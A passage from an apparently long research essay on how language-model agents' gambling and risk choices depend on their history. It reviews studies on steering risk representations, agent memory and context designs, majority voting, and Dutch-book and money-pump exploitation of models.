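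The lists of past payoffs are the closest thing in this study to a history of gains and losses. They moved every leading model's choices away from maximising expected value, slightly for most of the reasoning models and a great deal for the conversational ones. But nobody in the transcript has won or lost anything, and it may be correct to choose differently when given a list instead of the odds. Suppose a gamble has a 70 per cent chance of paying $100, and a list of 20 results shows 15 wins. An agent that maximises expected value should prefer a certain $72 if it reads the odds, because the gamble is then worth $70. If it reads only the list, it should estimate the gamble's value at about $75 and take the gamble.

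Ge and colleagues also fitted two versions of prospect theory to the same human answers. The two versions fit about equally well, but one gave a σ of 0.87, which is close to risk-neutral, and the other gave 0.04, which is extremely risk-averse. Three pairs of gambles are too few to determine four parameters, so similar estimates for a language model and a person are poor evidence that they choose in the same way.

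### Human-looking bids that follow a different rule

In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4), so the total is infinite. People still offer only small sums to play.

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for their highest bid to play a coin-toss game. At a temperature of 0.7, the median bid was $10, similar to what people bid. When they limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes its expected value $21, 26 of the 28 models bid in line with that figure at the same temperature. The typical model thus offered about twice as much for a game that can never pay more than the original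 and sometimes pays less.

People would presumably bid no more for the shorter game than for the original. The models seem to have calculated the expected value when it was finite and given a modest, plausible number when it was infinite. That number may have come from discussions of the paradox in their training data. If so, their caution in the original game came from recall, and it disappeared when a small change to the rules made the expected value finite.

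Asking models to imagine they were human had a limited effect on their choices. Huang and colleagues classified each model's answers to four altered versions of the game, which gave 112 response patterns. At a temperature of zero, adding "Imagine you are a human" raised the number of human-like patterns from 13 to 27 but left 73 of the 112 unchanged. They also compared matched pairs of Qwen models. The base models, trained only to continue text, gave human-like patterns in 2 of 42 cases, compared with 5 of 42 for the versions trained to follow instructions. If the models' choices came straight from human text, the base models should have been at least as human-like as the instruction-trained ones.

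The comparison covers three pairs of models from one company, though, and no people answered the altered questions. Huang and colleagues used earlier research to decide what counted as human-like. They inferred each model's rule from its bids, without examining the model's internal workings.

### Reading and steering risk inside a model

Lee and colleagues tested one simple kind of imitation in their slot-machine games by adding to the prompt an example game in which the player raises the stakes. Bankruptcies rose with the example in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule. The researchers conclude that imitation explains little of the harm from letting models choose their own bets. The test makes copying from the prompt an unlikely explanation for those models, but it can't rule out imitation of the training text, from which the models had already learned about gamblers.

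They then used the activations of the two open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict what share of its balance each model would bet on each slot-machine decision, after removing the effects of the balance and the round number. On games held back for testing, the predictions explained 17 per cent of the remaining variation for Gemma and 11 per cent for Llama. Predictions of the loss-chasing score explained 6 per cent for Gemma and 11 per cent for Llama.

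Researchers call this decoding. It shows that the internal numbers carry some information about the coming bet, but not that the model uses it to choose the bet. When Lee and colleagues shifted the internal numbers along the direction their predictions relied on, the bets didn't change.

A direction they built from the model's own bets did change how it bet. They scored each round by how large the bet was compared with the usual bet at the same balance and stage of the game. They then averaged the model's internal numbers over the boldest quarter of rounds and subtracted the average over the most cautious quarter. Adding this direction to six consecutive layers made both models bet a larger share of their balance, and random directions of the same size had a smaller effect. Removing it lowered the share by 3.7 percentage points for Gemma and 5.2 for Llama.

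The effect didn't carry over reliably to other games. Lee and colleagues tested ten combinations of a direction and a game, using directions that came from one kind of game or were shared by all of them. Choices moved as predicted in seven, one fewer than the threshold they had set in advance. They also chose the six layers by trying several sets and keeping the one with the largest effect, which may exaggerate the result.

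Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, also steered Gemma 2 9B. The model chose between two gambles, then compared the one it chose with a new one, repeating this 3,000 times with no record of earlier choices in the prompt. The gambles that last longest are the ones it prefers. The researchers looked for internal numbers that tracked these preferences and combined them into a direction. Adding the direction made the model more willing to gamble, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. One of the test questions was the familiar choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000.

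Zhu and colleagues built another direction from the difference between words about risk and words about safety, and it had little effect on choices. Walsh and Barkett found an internal pattern that distinguished settled losses from open ones, but it had no clear influence on how much Gemma 3 bet. At least in these small models, the representation of risk seems to be separate from whatever sets how much risk the model takes. A model may therefore have learned a lot about loss chasing without being prone to it.

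Steering is stronger evidence than decoding because it changes the behaviour. If adding a pattern raises bets, the pattern can cause larger bets, and if removing it lowers them, the pattern probably contributes to the model's ordinary betting. But neither result shows where the pattern came from. If Gemma had learned to bet boldly by imitating gamblers in its training text, its internal numbers would also encode that habit, and steering would work just as well.

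These experiments also leave open whether an earlier loss acts through the pattern, because Lee and colleagues compared bold rounds with cautious ones, not rounds after a loss with rounds after a win. A direct test would measure the pattern's strength in the two short histories described earlier, which both leave $90 but differ in whether the last bet won, and then make the strength equal in both. If the difference in bets disappeared, the loss would have been acting through the pattern.

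### Whether the origin matters for prediction

Whether a bias is imitation of people or a disposition of the model matters mainly for predicting choices in untested transcripts, because it determines which differences from the tested transcripts will affect those choices. If a model doubles its bet in 40 of 100 replays of a tested transcript, 40 per cent is the best forecast for the next replay, whatever the reason for the doubling.

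If gpt-oss-120B conforms because the prompt names Asch's experiment, the 83.3 per cent figure is almost no evidence of how an agent behaves at work, because its transcript is unlikely to mention Asch. If the model is playing a role, the system prompt matters most, and a developer who rewrites it has to test again. If the behaviour comes from language, a result from casino stories may not apply to software projects, or to the same story in French. A disposition should carry over between tasks, but not necessarily to the next version of the model. Replacing a conversational model with a reasoning model may change an agent's choices even if both were trained from the same base model.

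The evidence favours different explanations for different effects. Acting, or following a hint, best explains conformity in gpt-oss-120B, and later training best explains why reasoning models stay close to expected value. Recall is unlikely to explain why agents continued a dead-end search, because the documents they read were invented and didn't mention psychology. The agents are also unlikely to have been acting out a person who defends past decisions, since describing the earlier work as the agent's own in the summary made no detectable difference. The question is still open for loss chasing, because none of these studies varied both the name and the story of a repeated gamble in which the model had lost money.

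A developer can usefully test for these biases without knowing whether they are imitation of people or dispositions of the model. The developer can put the same decision and the same earlier loss into several transcripts that differ in story, language and system prompt, and pair each with a version without the loss. If the loss changes the choice by a similar amount in all of them, one measurement is a fair guide to new tasks of that kind. If the effect is large in one transcript and reversed in another, as in Payne's stories, the developer needs a separate measurement for each kind of task the agent will do.

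## Fresh contexts and carried memory

The software that runs an agent controls how much of the past the model receives. A developer who worries that an earlier loss will change a later bet can keep the loss out of the transcript, but this may also remove facts that the agent needs.

### What part of the past reaches a decision

Suppose an agent managing a client's account lost $30 in round 10. In round 50 it has $100 and must decide whether to take the $30 coin flip.

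If the software keeps the full transcript, the model receives every round, including the lost bet and anything the model wrote about it.

A sliding window keeps only the latest rounds, perhaps six, so the loss has dropped out long before round 50. It can still have an indirect effect, because it may have changed what the model did in round 11, which was in the transcript when the model chose in round 12, and so on. Clipping is a variant in which the transcript grows to a limit, such as 12 rounds, and the software then cuts it back to the latest round.

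A summary replaces old rounds with a short note, usually written by a model. The effect of the loss depends on how the note is worded. "The balance is $100" and "we are $30 down" both describe this account accurately, but only the second includes the loss.

With a memory store, the software adds saved notes, old transcripts or scripts to the model's context, choosing those that most resemble the current task. It therefore tends to bring back past bets just when the model is about to bet. A loss may stay out of the context during 39 rounds of routine work and return in round 50 because the new bet resembles the old one.

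When each decision gets a fresh context, the software writes a new prompt that gives the balance, the options and the odds. It can also send that prompt several times and act on the most common answer.

| Design | What reaches round 50 | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Every earlier round | Possible |
| Sliding window or clipping | The latest rounds, which older ones may have shaped | Possible |
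| Summary | Whatever the note includes, in its wording | Possible |
| Memory store with retrieval | Entries that resemble the current task | Possible |
| Fresh context | The present balance, options and odds | Guaranteed if the prompt contains nothing else |
| Vote over fresh samples | The same as for a fresh context | Guaranteed on the same condition |

"Possible" means that the model may choose as it would if it were starting fresh, but the design doesn't ensure this. A developer can also break separability on purpose by having the software record the agent's plan and hold the agent to it.

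The guarantee for fresh contexts is easy to lose. If an agent leaves a comment such as "third attempt at this fix" in a file, a fresh model that opens the file will see it. A fresh prompt may also leave out useful evidence about the odds.

### Models that copy their own answers

Wan and colleagues, who found that Qwen3-8B did worse with its full history than with the last six rounds, also measured the model's attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token influences the one being written. When Qwen wrote the tenth token of a new answer, it gave unusually high weight to tokens near the tenth position of its earlier answers. A model copying the form of its old answers would show this pattern, so it fits conversational inertia, but Wan and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it causes the poor results.

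A maze test shows how long the effect can last. The agent always started from the same position after four prefilled moves, which were either a direct route (left, left, up, up) or pacing back and forth (right, left, right, left). It then had 60 moves of its own. After the pacing start, an agent with a six-round window scored 3.1, while an agent with clipping, which regularly cut the transcript to a single round, scored 32.8. The pacing moves soon left the six-round window, but by then they had influenced the agent's own moves. Clipping did better because it left little to copy.

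Their remedy is to train the model on pairs of actions:

1. In a given state, the model chooses one action from its full history and one from the last six rounds.
2. The software carries out the action from the full history and adds the result to both transcripts, so both continue to describe the same state.
3. The researchers keep pairs in which the two actions differ and the histories differ by at least 20 rounds.
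4. Training raises the probability of the short-history action relative to the other one, with the short transcript as the input.

Nobody has to judge which action was better. The training used 8,000 pairs and changed 0.4 per cent of the model's parameters. The table gives average scores across the same eight kinds of task that supplied the training pairs.

| Context | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after |
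|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 54.4 | 59.0 | 48.3 | 47.9 |
| Window of six rounds | 64.9 | 67.4 | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| Summary | 68.8 | 70.8 | 57.9 | 58.3 |
| Clipping | 68.9 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 59.8 |

Training raised Qwen's scores by 2 to 5 points and barely changed Llama's. Clipping the untrained Qwen model's transcript raised its score by 14.5 points. The scores cover whole tasks, so they don't measure how often the long and short histories led to different actions in the same state.

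Adding a summary to a clipped transcript did not change Qwen's average, which suggests that summaries helped mostly by deleting old rounds. On a web research task, a summary without any recent rounds made answers worse. Agents with only a summary answered before the step limit in 64 per cent of runs, against 29 per cent for agents whose transcript was cleared without a summary, but their answers scored 37, against 56. Wan and colleagues suspect that errors in the summaries misled the agents.

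*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in conversations. A user gives a problem in pieces, or gives wrong figures and then corrects them, and the model replies after every message. The paper compares the model's last answer with its answer to a single prompt containing the whole, correct problem. Both versions supply the same facts, but only the conversation includes the model's earlier replies. Llama 3.1 8B solved 78 per cent of maths problems from a single prompt and 44 per cent over several turns with a simulated user.

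To find the cause, they examined conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a problem the model usually solved from a single prompt. GPT-4o attributed more than 70 to 90 per cent of these errors, depending on the model and task, to earlier replies rather than the final step, though this figure relies on one model's judgment. GPT-4o also found that final answers were about as similar to the previous reply in conversations that went well as in those that went badly. The models therefore seemed to stick to their earlier reasoning whether or not it was sound.

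Chen and colleagues then used the single-prompt answer as a training target. They rewarded correct replies and gave a smaller bonus to replies that resembled what the original model would write with the whole problem in one prompt. The bonus was the geometric mean of the probabilities the original model gave each token of the reply. After training, Llama 3.1 8B solved 65 per cent of the maths problems over several turns and 75 per cent from one prompt, which narrowed the gap from 34 points to 10.

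Across four smaller models, the average score over several turns rose by 10 to 14 points. Rewarding correct answers alone raised scores by 8 to 12 points, and the bonus added another 2 to 5. Although all the training problems were in maths, scores on programming problems also rose.

### Carrying history from one task to the next

In *Think or Remember*, Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on 32 sequences of simulated science tasks. Each sequence had four different tasks, followed by a repeat of the first. One group of agents started every task with a fresh transcript, a second kept the record of all earlier tasks, and a third kept the record but could delete it with a "clear memory" action, which they used 45 times. The new tasks in the table are the second, third and fourth of each sequence.

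| Transcript | New tasks solved, of 96 | All tasks solved, of 160 | Computing cost relative to fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh for each task | 30 | 47 | 1.00 |
| Carried | 17 | 34 | 0.60 |
| Carried, with the option to clear it | 25 | 42 | 0.98 |

The difference between fresh and carried transcripts on new tasks was 13.5 points, with a rough 95 per cent interval of 2 to 26 points if the tasks were independent. The gap was the same size when the software removed the model's earlier hidden reasoning from its transcript. In that case, the model solved 26 tasks with a fresh transcript and 13 with a carried one.

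Each of the three groups solved 17 of 64 on the first task and its repeat combined, so a record of the first attempt doesn't seem to have helped with the second. The experiment had no control with neutral text of the same length, so it can't show whether the agents did worse because of what the earlier tasks contained or because the transcript was longer. The runs with carried memory also cost less, so a developer who looked only at cost would choose the design that solved fewer tasks.

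Memory stores gave a different result in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026). Agents using three models worked through training tasks on three benchmarks, saved something from each task and then attempted new ones. The averages below cover all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the agent keeps between tasks | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
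| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries drawn from those attempts | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records, plus temporary guidance written for each task | 59.9% |

Agents that kept some memory nearly always did better than agents that kept none. However, adding rules to the stored records lowered success in seven of the nine combinations. Wang and colleagues propose that a mistaken rule leads the agent to act wrongly, and that the agent later draws the same rule from its stored record of that attempt, so deleting the original rule wouldn't stop the cycle. Their evidence for this cycle is an association between earlier and later rules.

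Their own design writes guidance from the records before each task and discards it afterwards. It also uses past results to choose which kind of guidance to write, so the comparison can't show that discarding the guidance caused the improvement.

### When the remembered past is out of date

Agents that remember a method may keep using it after it stops working. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models and small simulated services, such as a calendar. An agent completed one task and then received another of the same kind. Between the tasks, the service sometimes changed a detail without notice, such as renaming the field for an event's participants from "attendees" to "guests". The service still accepted calls in the old form, but saved the event without any participants.

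| Documentation of the service | No earlier task | Earlier task on the current version | Earlier task on a different version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out what a value means | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

When documentation is incomplete, relying on experience can be a good policy. If a fraction q of services have changed since the last task, an agent that reuses its old method succeeds in 100 − 77q per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for an agent without experience. Reusing the old method is therefore better as long as q is below about 0.48. An agent that expects changes to be rare should follow its memory, although it will sometimes be wrong.

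That defence doesn't work when the agent already has the correct information in its context. In some runs, the current tool definition in the transcript listed "guests", but agents still wrote "attendees". In such cases, only 49 per cent of runs with an out-of-date method succeeded. At most 6 per cent of experienced agents searched the documentation before making a change, whether or not their experience was still valid.

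On tasks that needed information from an earlier task, an out-of-date method lowered success by 53 points when the earlier task was in the conversation, and by 20 to 30 points when the agent had a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved script. Success also fell as agents gained more out-of-date experience, from 46 per cent after one earlier task in the conversation to 26 per cent after ten.

Telling agents that the service had been updated raised success only from 46 to 50 per cent. An instruction to read the documentation raised success to 99 per cent when placed next to the request, but lowered it to 29 per cent when placed in the system prompt. Asking agents to check the stored result raised success to 91 per cent but more than doubled the number of model calls.

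Xu and colleagues also replaced the agents' own earlier task with a prefilled one. When the prefilled version included a step that checked the result, agents copied that step and 88 per cent succeeded despite the change, compared with 58 per cent when the step was left out. A study using only the version with the check would have found about a fifth of the harm that the agents' own histories caused.

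### Memories that change later preferences

Memories can also shift an agent's choices on unrelated questions. In *Shachi*, Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) let GPT-4o-mini agents take part in a simulated social network or a simulated economy, then gave them the bias tests of Malberg and colleagues without clearing their memories. Compared with agents that had no such memories, agents from the social network valued immediate rewards more and favoured their own group more. Those from the economy showed less loss aversion and a stronger endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it.

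The shifts in the agents' choices are direct evidence of history dependence, because the questions were the same and the memories concerned other matters. Kuroki and colleagues suggest that agents that had experienced gains and losses became less sensitive to losses. However, they ran the experiment only three times. They also compared the memories with no memories instead of neutral ones, so the shifts might come partly from having any long text in the transcript.

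A smaller study by Liu (2026), *Memory Contagion*, tested whether one agent's habit could pass to another through a memory store. A scoring program that favoured long answers selected which answers to store, and a second agent retrieved them for new tasks. An older DeepSeek model picked up the preference for length. Replacing the stored answers with merged summaries reduced the effect by 84 per cent. A newer DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't pick it up, and a preference for citing authorities didn't spread in any of 15 controlled runs. Each run had only six test tasks, and Claude had a single run, so this is weak evidence that newer models are immune.

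### What a reset loses

Some tasks require information from earlier ones. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, a request might refer to "my review panel", whose members the user had named in an earlier task. Agents without access to that task succeeded 3 to 10 per cent of the time. In the auction simulation used by Kuroki and colleagues, bidders have to keep track of earlier transactions, and an agent built without memory scored 38 per cent lower.

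The loss can be large even when the software deletes only the model's earlier reasoning and keeps its actions and their results. When Wisznia and colleagues did this to agents answering questions that required facts from several documents, the share of correct answers fell by 9 to 23 percentage points across four models. Qwen3-30B fell the most, from 39 of 88 questions to 19. On the science tasks, the same deletion made no clear difference to the Qwen3 models and helped gpt-oss-20b. That model solved 20 of 88 tasks without its earlier reasoning and 3 with it. The best amount of reasoning to keep therefore depends on both the task and the model.

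Cutting an agent's history can also remove its record of progress. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 on the simulated household tasks with its full history, 52.5 with a window and 54.5 with clipping. An agent that has searched three of five cupboards needs to know which three, and one that has tried a jammed drawer four times needs to know that, or it will try again.

Commitments are easy to overlook because the current options may look the same without them. Suppose a client says in round 3 that no bet should exceed $20. If a fresh prompt in round 50 gives only the balance and the odds, the model could take a $30 coin flip. Similarly, an agent like McClennen's can keep to a plan only if it has a record of it.

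I think the best compromise is a fresh prompt that carries forward selected facts. In the account example, the prompt should include the balance, the $20 limit and anything the earlier rounds revealed about the odds. It can leave out the amount lost that morning, who chose the losing bet and the model's comments about it, unless the client has a reason to care about them. Where possible, the software should read the facts directly from the account, because a note written by the model may be wrong or include details that the fresh context was meant to remove.

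### Voting over fresh samples

A model that answers at random with fixed probabilities can give a bad answer by chance. The software can reduce this noise by sending the same fresh prompt many times and taking the majority answer. The table shows how often the majority picks the better of two options when the samples are independent.

| Chance that one sample is right | 5 samples | 25 samples | 101 samples |
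|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

Voting makes the answer the model already favours more likely to be chosen, much as lowering the temperature does. In the 40 per cent case, the prompt or the model's training pushes every sample towards the worse option, so adding votes makes the mistake more likely.

This also applies to a past loss. Suppose every sample is drawn from the same transcript, and the loss in it raises the chance of betting from 40 to 60 per cent. With a majority vote of 25 samples, the loss raises that chance from 15 to 85 per cent. The vote reduces the noise in the model's choice but makes the choice depend much more on history. Samples drawn in fresh contexts avoid this because those contexts don't include the loss. But if they all include the same slanted summary, the samples share its slant.

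Voting also does not make a model keep to its plans. In the invented example, a model chose B in 70 per cent of plans but at only 40 per cent of reached nodes. Taking 25 votes at each point would change these figures to 98 and 15 per cent, widening the gap between plan and choice from 30 points to about 83.

Voting can even produce a cycle from rankings that have none. The model that follows one of three rankings at random, XYZ, YZX or ZXY, gives cyclic answers a third of the time with one sample for each pair of options. With 25 votes for each pair, the majority answers form a cycle nearly 90 per cent of the time, because the model usually chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

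Changing the prompt between samples can remove some biases that the samples share. If a model favours whichever option comes first, showing each order in half of the samples cancels the advantage in a close choice, because reversing the order reverses the bias. Translating a story may not help. In Payne's border dispute, models chose the certain option more often for gains than for losses in both English and French, so a vote that mixed the two languages would still show this difference.

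## When a money pump works against a model that responds to its history

Giving a model a fresh context for every decision keeps past losses from influencing its choices, but it also removes the record of earlier trades. The model then can't detect when it is about to pay for a swap that undoes the one it just paid for.

In the pump for the independence axiom, an agent holding C (a 25 per cent chance of $3,000) can pay $10 to swap it for D (a 20 per cent chance of $4,000). If a 25 per cent event then gives it B (an 80 per cent chance of $4,000), it can pay another $10 to swap B for A ($3,000 for certain). It is then worse off than if it had kept C.

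Models choose probabilistically, so suppose a model with no history pays for D 80 per cent of the time and pays to swap B for A 90 per cent of the time. These invented rates show how the same pump affects agents that use their past differently.

### Three agents and one pump

An agent that decides each trade in a fresh context has four possible results.

| What happens | Chance | Compared with keeping C |
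|---|---|---|
| It refuses D | 20% | No change |
| It pays for D and the 25 per cent event does not occur | 60% | $10 worse |
| It pays for D, receives B and pays to swap it for A | 18% | $20 worse |
| It pays for D, receives B and keeps it | 2% | $190 better on average |

On average the agent pays $9.80 in fees but ends up only $5.80 worse off, because in rare runs it keeps B, which is worth $200 more than A on average. The trader loses money on those runs, so the pump is profitable only if the agent reliably makes the second swap. If the agent swapped B for A less than about 76 per cent of the time, the trader would lose money on average. At 90 per cent, the trader would earn about $580 over 100 rounds, and the agent would have no transcript showing that it had been through this before.

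Suppose the agent writes down a plan to take D and keep B, and the plan stays in its transcript. If it follows the plan, it pays $10 once and gets the gamble it wanted. D is worth $50 more than C on average, so the trader loses an average of $40 each time.

Even an unreliable plan helps. If the agent followed it in one run in six and otherwise chose as it would in a fresh context, it would swap B for A 75 per cent of the time, just too rarely for the trader to profit on average. These averages treat a risky dollar like a certain one, but the agent may prefer A because it dislikes risk. Models also don't always keep to their plans, as Lee and colleagues found when models in their gambling game raised their targets. If a summary that records only "holds B" replaces the agent's history, the plan is lost and the agent is as exposed as one in a fresh context.

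When an agent chases losses, the pump's result depends on when a loss occurs. Suppose that after losing $1,000 on something unrelated, the agent pays to swap B for A only 20 per cent of the time, because B's larger prize could win the money back. If the loss comes just before the second offer in the four-gamble pump, the agent usually keeps B, and its average gain is $23.60. Without the loss, it does as badly as the fresh-context agent.

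A trader can do better against this agent by offering the two swaps from the earlier loss-chasing example, B for A and then A for B, at $10 each. Suppose an agent holding A pays to swap it for B 10 per cent of the time normally and 80 per cent of the time after the loss.

| When the $1,000 loss occurs | Pays to swap B for A | Then pays to swap back | Pays $20 to end where it started |
|---|---|---|---|
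| Never | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Before both offers | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Between the offers | 90% | 80% | 72% |

The trader profits because the loss changes the agent's preferences, which are otherwise fairly steady. In general, whoever supplies the history can influence the choice.

### Dutch books against language models

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) reports that ChatGPT failed to recognise that some statements were equivalent, which left it open to Dutch books. Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) showed that people could exploit models' incoherent probabilities with Dutch books and their cyclic preferences with money pumps, and also tried to remove these weaknesses by correcting the models' outputs afterwards. Andrews's summary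 gives no amounts.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, estimated the profit that could be guaranteed by betting against each of fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. They asked 14 such questions, covering four ranges and their combinations, each in a separate session. A program then found the bets that would guarantee the largest profit at the model's stated probabilities.

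In one case, a model gave a 40.00 per cent chance to a small fall in a stock, 38.33 per cent to a small rise and 81.67 per cent to either. The last figure should have been 78.33, the sum of the first two. At those prices, someone could buy tickets on the small fall and the small rise, sell a ticket on the combined range, and gain about 1.1 cents per dollar of tickets whatever the stock did.

The average guaranteed profit on tickets with a total face value of $100 ranged from 21 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to $19.94 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even the lower figure is too large to come from rounding. But Andrews and Sarkar calculated these profits by treating the models' stated probabilities as prices. They placed no bets, and a model might refuse the bets if someone offered them.

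The profit also depended on how the questions were asked. When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions together, the profit fell almost to zero. When the prompt for a single question included an irrelevant note, such as one saying that the requester's phone battery was at 70 per cent, the profit usually rose, in some cases to around ten times its original level.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference with forecasting questions about politics, technology and other real events. They tested three models on 30 sets of related questions, asked in separate chats or in one conversation. In separate chats, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and probability rule. In one conversation, the rate was 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

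In these tests, depending on the past protects a model from inconsistency, because it can see its earlier answers and make later ones fit them. This doesn't make the answers correct, so a model whose first answer is badly wrong may give several more wrong answers that agree with it.

A trader can also spread the bets over time. Suppose a model gives an event a 60 per cent chance today. Tomorrow's news will change that estimate, and the average of the possible new estimates, weighted by the model's own probabilities for the news, is 50 per cent. The trader sells the model a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, for 60 cents, and buys it back tomorrow at the model's new price. Side bets on the news, at the model's odds, cancel the variation in that price, so the model gets back 50 cents whatever the news and loses 10 cents. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) proves that the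 largest share of its wealth that a model can lose with certainty in this way is D/(1 + D), where D is the distance between the current probabilities and the expected later ones. Here D is 0.1, so the share is about 9 per cent.

Each of these bets is fair given the transcript at the time the trader offers it. The trader cannot use them to exploit a model that updates correctly on news, however much its estimates move.

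### Goldstein's argument

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that no amount of training data or computing power can remove these weaknesses, because they come from how language models produce text. He shows that even a model whose probabilities for words reflect consistent views about the world can give incoherent answers.

Suppose a model is unsure about a race that Red and Blue can't both win. It spreads its probability over three views, each coherent on its own.

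| Probability the model gives the view | Red wins | Blue wins | Red or Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If software always picks the model's most likely answer, the model gives Red a 30 per cent chance of winning and Blue 40 per cent. But it also gives "Red or Blue" 30 per cent, because two of the views lead to that figure and their combined probability is 0.6. It will therefore pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if Red wins and $40 for the same ticket on Blue, then sell a ticket that pays $100 if either wins for $30, losing $40 whoever wins.

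A person with the same uncertainty could average the three views and get 21, 25 and 46 per cent, which are coherent. Goldstein points out that picking the most likely answer is different from averaging. In his similar example about preferences, a model spreads its probability over several rankings of three options. Its most likely answers then form a cycle, each with a probability of 60 per cent, and a trader can charge a fee for every swap.

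The example fails if one view has a probability above one half, because that view's answers would always be the likeliest, and they would be coherent. Goldstein acknowledges this, but he expects models to remain uncertain because the text they learn from varies and training penalises extreme predictions. If the software draws answers at random, his argument needs only some spread over conflicting views, which will sometimes produce contradictory answers.

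Goldstein considers three ways out of the problem. The most important is that a model answering in one running conversation can take its earlier answers into account. After saying 30 per cent for Red and 40 per cent for Blue, it can recognise that only 70 per cent is consistent for Red or Blue. Goldstein accepts that nothing in the architecture prevents this, and suggests that each conversation might count as an agent even if the underlying model doesn't. He compares such an agent to a resolute chooser, who avoids the pump by keeping to a plan. The results of Filbry and colleagues support him on this point.

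A model might also have coherent internal beliefs that its outputs fail to express. Goldstein replies that beliefs are supposed to combine with desires to produce sensible actions, and that internal states that produce exploitable choices don't do this.

Finally, a model might be certain of its answers about probability and preference, or might give up the consistency between word probabilities that the argument assumes. Goldstein thinks either would make the model worse at predicting text. Goldstein's reply is weaker for models that reason before answering. Such a model can write out the calculation, average the three views and reach 21 per cent, after which it is nearly certain of its final answer. In one test, Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models came close to the exact probabilities whenever these could be calculated with a formula, so uncertainty about the next word doesn't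 have to lead to incoherent forecasts.

The measured failures also seem to have a different cause. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95 per cent of the time, so it rarely chose between competing answers. Its answers to related questions were inconsistent with each other, which means that its word probabilities lacked the consistency Goldstein assumed in his ideal model. Training might fix this without changing the architecture. Song and colleagues found few preference cycles even in old Llama models, although some of those models may have ignored the content of the gambles.

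Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from AI systems that turned against them, and that short conversations might therefore be safer than long ones. But short conversations would also let anyone take money from well-behaved systems.

### Which of the pump's premises hold for current models

The pump assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same from one trade to the next. There is good evidence for this when the transcript doesn't change, but the evidence is poor when it does, and each trade adds to the transcript unless the software resets it. An irrelevant note can change a forecast, and Payne's stories changed how models chose between equivalent gambles. Reasoning models have steadier preferences, but Ge and colleagues found that these models come close to maximising expected value. An agent that maximised expected value would choose B over A and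 D over C, so the pump would not work on it. The assumption therefore seems to hold best for models that lack the preferences the pump exploits.

Another premise is that the agent knows which trades are coming. The agent in the simple pump doesn't use this knowledge, and a model in a fresh context doesn't have it. Rabinowicz describes the exploiter in such arguments as a bookie who knows no more than the agent, but a trader facing a model in a fresh context knows the whole series of trades. If a model sells a share for $100 to someone who knows it will be worth $130 tomorrow, the loss isn't evidence against the model's preferences.

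This objection has force, but ignorance alone doesn't make the pump work. An agent that maximises expected utility and doesn't know about the later offer might pay $10 to swap C for D. But then it would also prefer B to A, so it would refuse the second swap. The fresh-context agent loses because it has both incomplete information and preferences that violate independence. Removing either would stop the simple pump, so the agent's losses alone don't show which is responsible. An experimenter could test this by describing every trade to the model before the first one. If the model still pays twice, ignorance can't be the explanation. None of the experiments on language models described so far includes this test.

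The objection is weaker for Dutch books. A forecaster with coherent probabilities doesn't need to know which other questions are coming, because the right answer to each is the same either way. GPT-OSS-120B did better when it saw all 14 questions together, which shows that it could give answers that fit together, but not that its separate answers were reasonable.

Some of Gustafsson's money pumps work on an agent that knows every offer and reasons backwards from the last one. Whether models reason this way without prompting is largely untested. The calculation for a two-step pump is short, and the reasoning models tested by Filbry and colleagues managed harder ones. But models don't always do calculations they are capable of, as the separate forecasting questions show. The less stable choices in Cook and colleagues' job-search task are only weak evidence against the premise that models reason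 backwards unprompted, because that task also differed from the one-step game in other ways.

The pump also assumes that one agent makes all the trades. On Goldstein's view, a new transcript may start a new agent, and then no single agent has accepted a series of trades that leaves it worse off. That could matter for whether the model is irrational, but the client pays every fee either way. If the model's preferences violate independence, fresh contexts make the trades more likely to lose the client money.

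### Whether losses and training push models towards expected utility

A company that runs many trading agents will notice the ones that lose money. It can replace them or train against their mistakes, so the remaining agents should become harder to exploit. This is the simplest reason to expect models to come closer to maximizing expected utility.

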